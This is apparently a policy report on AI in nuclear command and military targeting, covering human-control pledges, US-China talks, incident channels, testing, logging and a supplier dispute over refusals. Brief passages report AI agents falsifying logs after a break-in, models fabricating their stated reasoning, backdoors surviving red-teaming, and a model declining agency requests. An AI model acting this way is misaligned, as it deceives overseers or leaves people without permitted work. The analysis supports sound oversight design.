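If software scans 10,000 sites and wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have to sort any real finds from 100 false alarms. A government that accused its rival based on the flags alone would soon lose credibility, so a person needs to check each one and, ideally, inspectors should have the right to visit the site. Counting the warheads inside a missile also requires inspection on the ground, because satellites can't see inside it.

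Software that helps treaty inspectors count missile launchers in satellite images could also help an attacker find the launchers once it became accurate enough, and a state under surveillance can't tell which use its rival intends. Inspectors can work with week-old images, because a launcher that existed last week still counts, but an attacker needs to know where the launcher is now. States could therefore agree to exchange images after a delay long enough for the launchers to have moved, although that wouldn't stop either side from using its own satellites in real time.

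## What human control and other safeguards can do

Governments can count a rival's missile launchers by satellite, but they can't see whether a person or a program would decide to fire them. They have mostly relied on promises about this, and those promises leave out many of the ways AI can affect a nuclear decision.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise the same year, and the three governments repeated the idea in a UN working paper. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI.

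China took two more years to persuade and agreed to less. In November 2024 Biden and Xi said that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, since each government only put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, but that he counts it as a win by the standards of US-Chinese arms control.

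| Pledge | Decision to launch | Warning, analysis and options |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered where "critical to informing" the president |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered in similar words, without naming AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act for 2025, Section 1638 | Covers carrying out the president's decision | Not covered |
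| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as a US official described it | Covered if it counts as a "major" operation | Unclear |

Software that merges warning data, summarises intelligence and drafts options is used before the president decides anything, so only the two pledges of 2022 clearly apply to it. Even those pledges permit a lot, because a duty officer who reads a merged summary and passes it on counts as a human in the loop even if he could not see that the radars disagreed with the satellites.

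The State Department once tried to get other governments to endorse the broader wording. It included the sentence about "informing" in the first draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI, but they do not bind member states.

A human decision to launch may also cover less than it sounds. Vaddi imagines a president who approves one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region hit their targets without anyone approving each attack. He was thinking decades ahead, and no US nuclear weapon works this way now. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, insists that a human make the first decision but expects governments to delegate later ones to machines once nuclear weapons are flying. He would also accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear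 weapons for the foreseeable future.

### The US-China talks of 2026

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

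Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the same interview he also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). When reporters asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had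 not gone into definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

Without definitions, the understanding rules out very little. People approved the American strikes on the first day of the war in Iran, including the one on the school in Minab, so those strikes would have satisfied either of Bessent's versions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations.

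*Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration repeats an old principle and contains no Russian promise about AI. On AI, Putin said only that the three broadly agreed to pay attention to some of its security risks.

The incident channel is more concrete, but it also lacks details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what counts as an incident and who would be at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of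 the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding like those in Payne's games, where models treated every accident as deliberate. But a message alone may not be enough. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a military network and the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the other government meant it. If a government that had an accident would say so 95% of the time, and an attacker would claim an accident 80% of the time, the message would lower the estimate only to about 46%. If the message came with technical records that an attacker could fake 10% of the time, the estimate would drop to about 10%. Whether the channel calms a crisis may therefore depend on what records each side keeps and is willing to share.

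### Limits on where and how staff use the software

Many of the remaining safeguards depend on each state alone. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision-support software, and be ready to change its settings as conditions change. This addresses distribution shift. For example, if a detector finds 98% of launchers on open ground but 68% under trees, a commander could authorise it for open ground and assign wooded areas to analysts.

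Maven's reported accuracy of under 30% in bad weather shows that such a limit would help in some conditions. But no public study shows whether commanders keep to their limits, and the person who sets a limit can usually lift it. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on convenient software in extreme situations, when they are most willing to take risks. Commanders are also most likely to want an exception in those situations.

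Commanders can also limit the kinds of questions staff ask AI. Software can predict a missile's path well because the path follows physical laws. No comparable laws or data exist for what an enemy government will do, and CSET says that better software cannot remove all of that uncertainty. Commanders could let staff use a model to calculate where a missile will land, but not to estimate whether the other side is about to launch one.

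Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. At a minimum, he wants national security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would let a president's advisers see which claims to check. But a summary may pass through several offices before it reaches a nuclear planner, and each office would have to keep the disclosure attached.

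### Testing the people along with the software

Tests of software alone leave out the people who are supposed to catch its errors. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, calls for a standard way of assessing AI in nuclear systems before the Pentagon adopts it. Testers would have real operators use the software in realistic conditions, for instance when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks and watch how the software and its operators respond.

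Measuring how well operators catch planted errors takes far fewer trials than proving that software almost never fails. If rested operators catch 80% of the errors and exhausted ones catch 50%, a standard statistical test with about 40 planted errors in each condition would detect the difference roughly four times in five. A command could run the trials in a few days and use the results to set shift lengths.

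Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that backdoors can survive red-teaming. They still want the Pentagon to pay for more testing without waiting for the assessment framework due in 2027, and to build simulated "military ranges" where researchers can observe models under time pressure.

The Federation's memo also notes that the Nuclear Weapons Council, the US body that endorses requirements for the nuclear arsenal, has no member whose main job is AI. The memo proposes adding DARPA and the Pentagon's chief AI office to the council. Otherwise, a red team that finds a fault might have no one to report it to among the officials who decide what to buy.

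### Separate data and automatic re-checks

Independent data sources have the best record of any safeguard against false information. They helped expose the Cold War false alarms, and one might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Yet neither CSET's five main recommendations nor the four from Rosen and Anderson-Samways include independent sources. Those recommendations focus on operators, testing and purchasing.

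One reason may be that a second set of warning satellites is very expensive and takes years to build. For fixed targets, an automatic re-check can use a source as cheap as a public map, as long as the check does not rely on the target's own file.

The only evidence that Palantir's new re-check works is an anonymous remark that it has caught some anomalies. The Pentagon could learn more by running it on the target list from 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. Investigators probably know by now that some sites on that list were civilian, so they could count how many of those the program flags and how many legitimate targets it flags by mistake. The Pentagon could publish both numbers without revealing any targets.

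### Logs and a named person

The public still doesn't know who failed to verify the Minab data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want the software to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.

Records change an officer's incentives by making mistakes easier to trace. If logs raised the share of mistaken strikes that come to light from one in five to one in two, the self-interested officer in the earlier example would start refusing targets at a 17% chance of error instead of 33%.

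Naming an officer accountable for each strike protects nobody if that officer lacks time to check it. Ten officers sharing 1,000 strikes a day would have less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, the rule would mainly determine who gets blamed. It would work better with a daily limit on the number of strikes each officer may answer for, which would also slow the campaign when there are too few officers.

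A language model's readable reasoning is less dependable than an ordinary log because the model can fabricate its reasons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to buy only systems whose explanations reflect how they actually reached an answer. There is no generally accepted way to prove that a system meets this standard. Fujimoto and Benz say that research into how neural networks reach their answers is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

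Even ordinary logs need protection from tampering. In the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A command should therefore store its records where the software can't alter them.

CSET suggests giving each unit a responsible AI officer who records the software's flaws and users' mistakes and reports them up the chain of command, much as the armed services already do for accidents. This would help with errors that repeat. If one unit discovered that a recognition model mistakes irrigation pipes for launchers, other units could learn of it without making the same mistaken strike. Such reporting would help less against a trick that an enemy uses only once, on the first night of a war.

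### Training for more than the operators

The evidence that training reduces automation bias is still weak, but teaching staff what a particular tool does not do is more obviously useful. A one-page list of the checks that Maven did not perform might have corrected some Centcom staff's expectations of it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the output and the technicians who maintain the system. This makes sense because operators were not the only people who approved the Minab strike.

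Training also goes out of date. If a supplier changes the model every four months and a unit qualifies once a year, its operators end the year using the third model since their examination. CSET proposes continuous certification, in which units share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Those figures would have to include errors found independently of the unit's reviewers, because otherwise a unit whose reviewers missed every error would appear to have perfect software.

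### Fail-safe reviews

A fault may arise between two systems that each work properly, as happened with the simulated radar target in March 1980. The US nuclear command network has more than 200 components, which form at least 19,900 possible pairs, and suppliers will test few of those pairs together.

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how a state's nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that they should be extended to AI. She thinks human control is not enough, because it is unclear what control means when leaders depend on AI assessments or have too little time to decide without them. A review could start by listing where AI already affects the nuclear system, including through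 the intelligence and cyber tools around it.

The repairs after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the nearest thing to evidence that examining the whole path from sensor to command post works, because they followed such an examination. It did not end the problem, as false events still occurred in 1985. It also came after the alarms, whereas Williams wants governments to do this before one happens.

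AI makes the reviewers' job harder. Williams notes that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. If a state held a review every five years and replaced its models every four months, the reviewers would examine one model in 15. They would do better to judge the rules for replacing models, such as which tests a new one must pass and who may stop it, because the rules last longer than any model.

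Reviews also don't require trust between rivals. A government can examine its own system in secret and fix the problems it finds, and its rival will be safer without ever being told.

### Whether a supplier can set the limits

A company that builds a model may know better than its customer where the model fails, and it can write limits into its terms of use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested how effective such limits are. Anthropic insisted on keeping certain restrictions in its contract. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. McGuire says Anthropic argued that the technology for fully autonomous weapons was not ready, but did not oppose such weapons permanently.

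On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States began bombing Iran using a targeting system that reportedly included Claude, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation lets the government stop contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The Pentagon argues that forces can't depend on a tool that may refuse to work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The government feared that people would die if the model refused mid-operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The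 company says that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI policy, and that US firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which was made under two laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation under one law "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", so the majority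 did not require hostile intent. The majority held that Anthropic's training of the model could restrict operations even if the company had no access to it after delivery, and that the order was a response to a rejected contract term rather than to the company's advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government asked it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Anthropic's products.

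So far the dispute suggests that a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard. They bind a customer only while it has no good alternative, and Trump has told the agencies to buy from several suppliers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the ruling could allow the government to act against other American companies whose restrictions interfere with operations, which gives companies a reason not to impose restrictions. A company would also rarely learn that a customer had broken its terms on a classified network.

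A refusal trained into the model does not rely on the customer's cooperation, but it creates the danger the Pentagon describes, because an officer might discover it during an attack. Suppliers could reduce that danger by documenting what the model will refuse and letting the customer test it beforehand. The disputed terms concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, so they would not have restricted most targeting, such as Claude's reported work in Iran, where it helped organise targets that people then approved.

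The Pentagon also has a fair point that if companies choose which lawful operations to support, a commander's options depend on unelected executives. Congress could set the limits, which would leave suppliers and the Pentagon less to dispute in contracts. The work of setting those limits has hardly begun, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons omits advisory software.

### Whether restraint gives up an advantage

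Liao says that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. An American commander might reasonably ask why his side should accept limits. The strength of this objection depends on which limit he means.

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches requires a state to give up very little. McGuire recalls that when he proposed the idea in 2021, Pentagon officials found it odd and wondered why anyone would do otherwise. A state that never intended to automate launches loses nothing by promising not to, but for the same reason the promise changes little. It would matter if a government later felt tempted by an automatic response, as Lowther and McGiffin were in 2019. Human control also protects against a mistaken launch whether or not the rival makes the same promise.

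Checking targets can even add to military strength, because a missile that hits a school could have been used against a military target. If 34 of a day's 1,000 targets are out of date, a check that removes most of them saves about 30 missiles, at one missile per target. Checking takes time, which matters more when a target is about to move, so a command might reasonably require the check for fixed sites and relax it for launchers on the road.

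Long testing delays the use of better models. If suppliers released a new model every four months, a force that tested each one for fifteen weeks would almost always be one model behind an opponent that skipped the trials. The opponent would have the better model on average, but also a greater chance of an unknown fault. Which matters more depends on the task. For sorting maintenance records, the newer model is probably worth the risk. For early warning, one false alarm of an unfamiliar kind would matter much more than an extra percentage point of accuracy.

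### Promises that a rival can't check

Rivals have verified arms control agreements by measuring physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, although the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that let inspectors distinguish them by the neutrons from their warheads, without taking a missile apart.

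Software has no such signature. An inspector who saw a program wait for human approval could not know whether it still did the next day, because an engineer can change the code in minutes and keep a second copy elsewhere. Even reading the code would not be enough to predict how a trained model will behave. Inspections would also require a state to open its nuclear command system to the country it is meant to deter, and Vaddi points out that governments already guard the details of their military AI closely.

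AI also develops faster than governments negotiate, and private companies build most of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits. Governments could describe their testing rules to each other, say which nuclear functions they keep free of machine learning, or warn each other of incidents. A government could lie about any of this, but if the lie were exposed, other governments would be less likely to believe its later warnings.

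A rule built into hardware is easier to inspect than one written in code. If a launch requires two officers to turn keys on a circuit with no data connection, a visiting inspector can trace the wiring. This would give a rival some assurance about the final step, at least on the day of the visit, but it would not show what the officers had read on their screens or whether software had written it.
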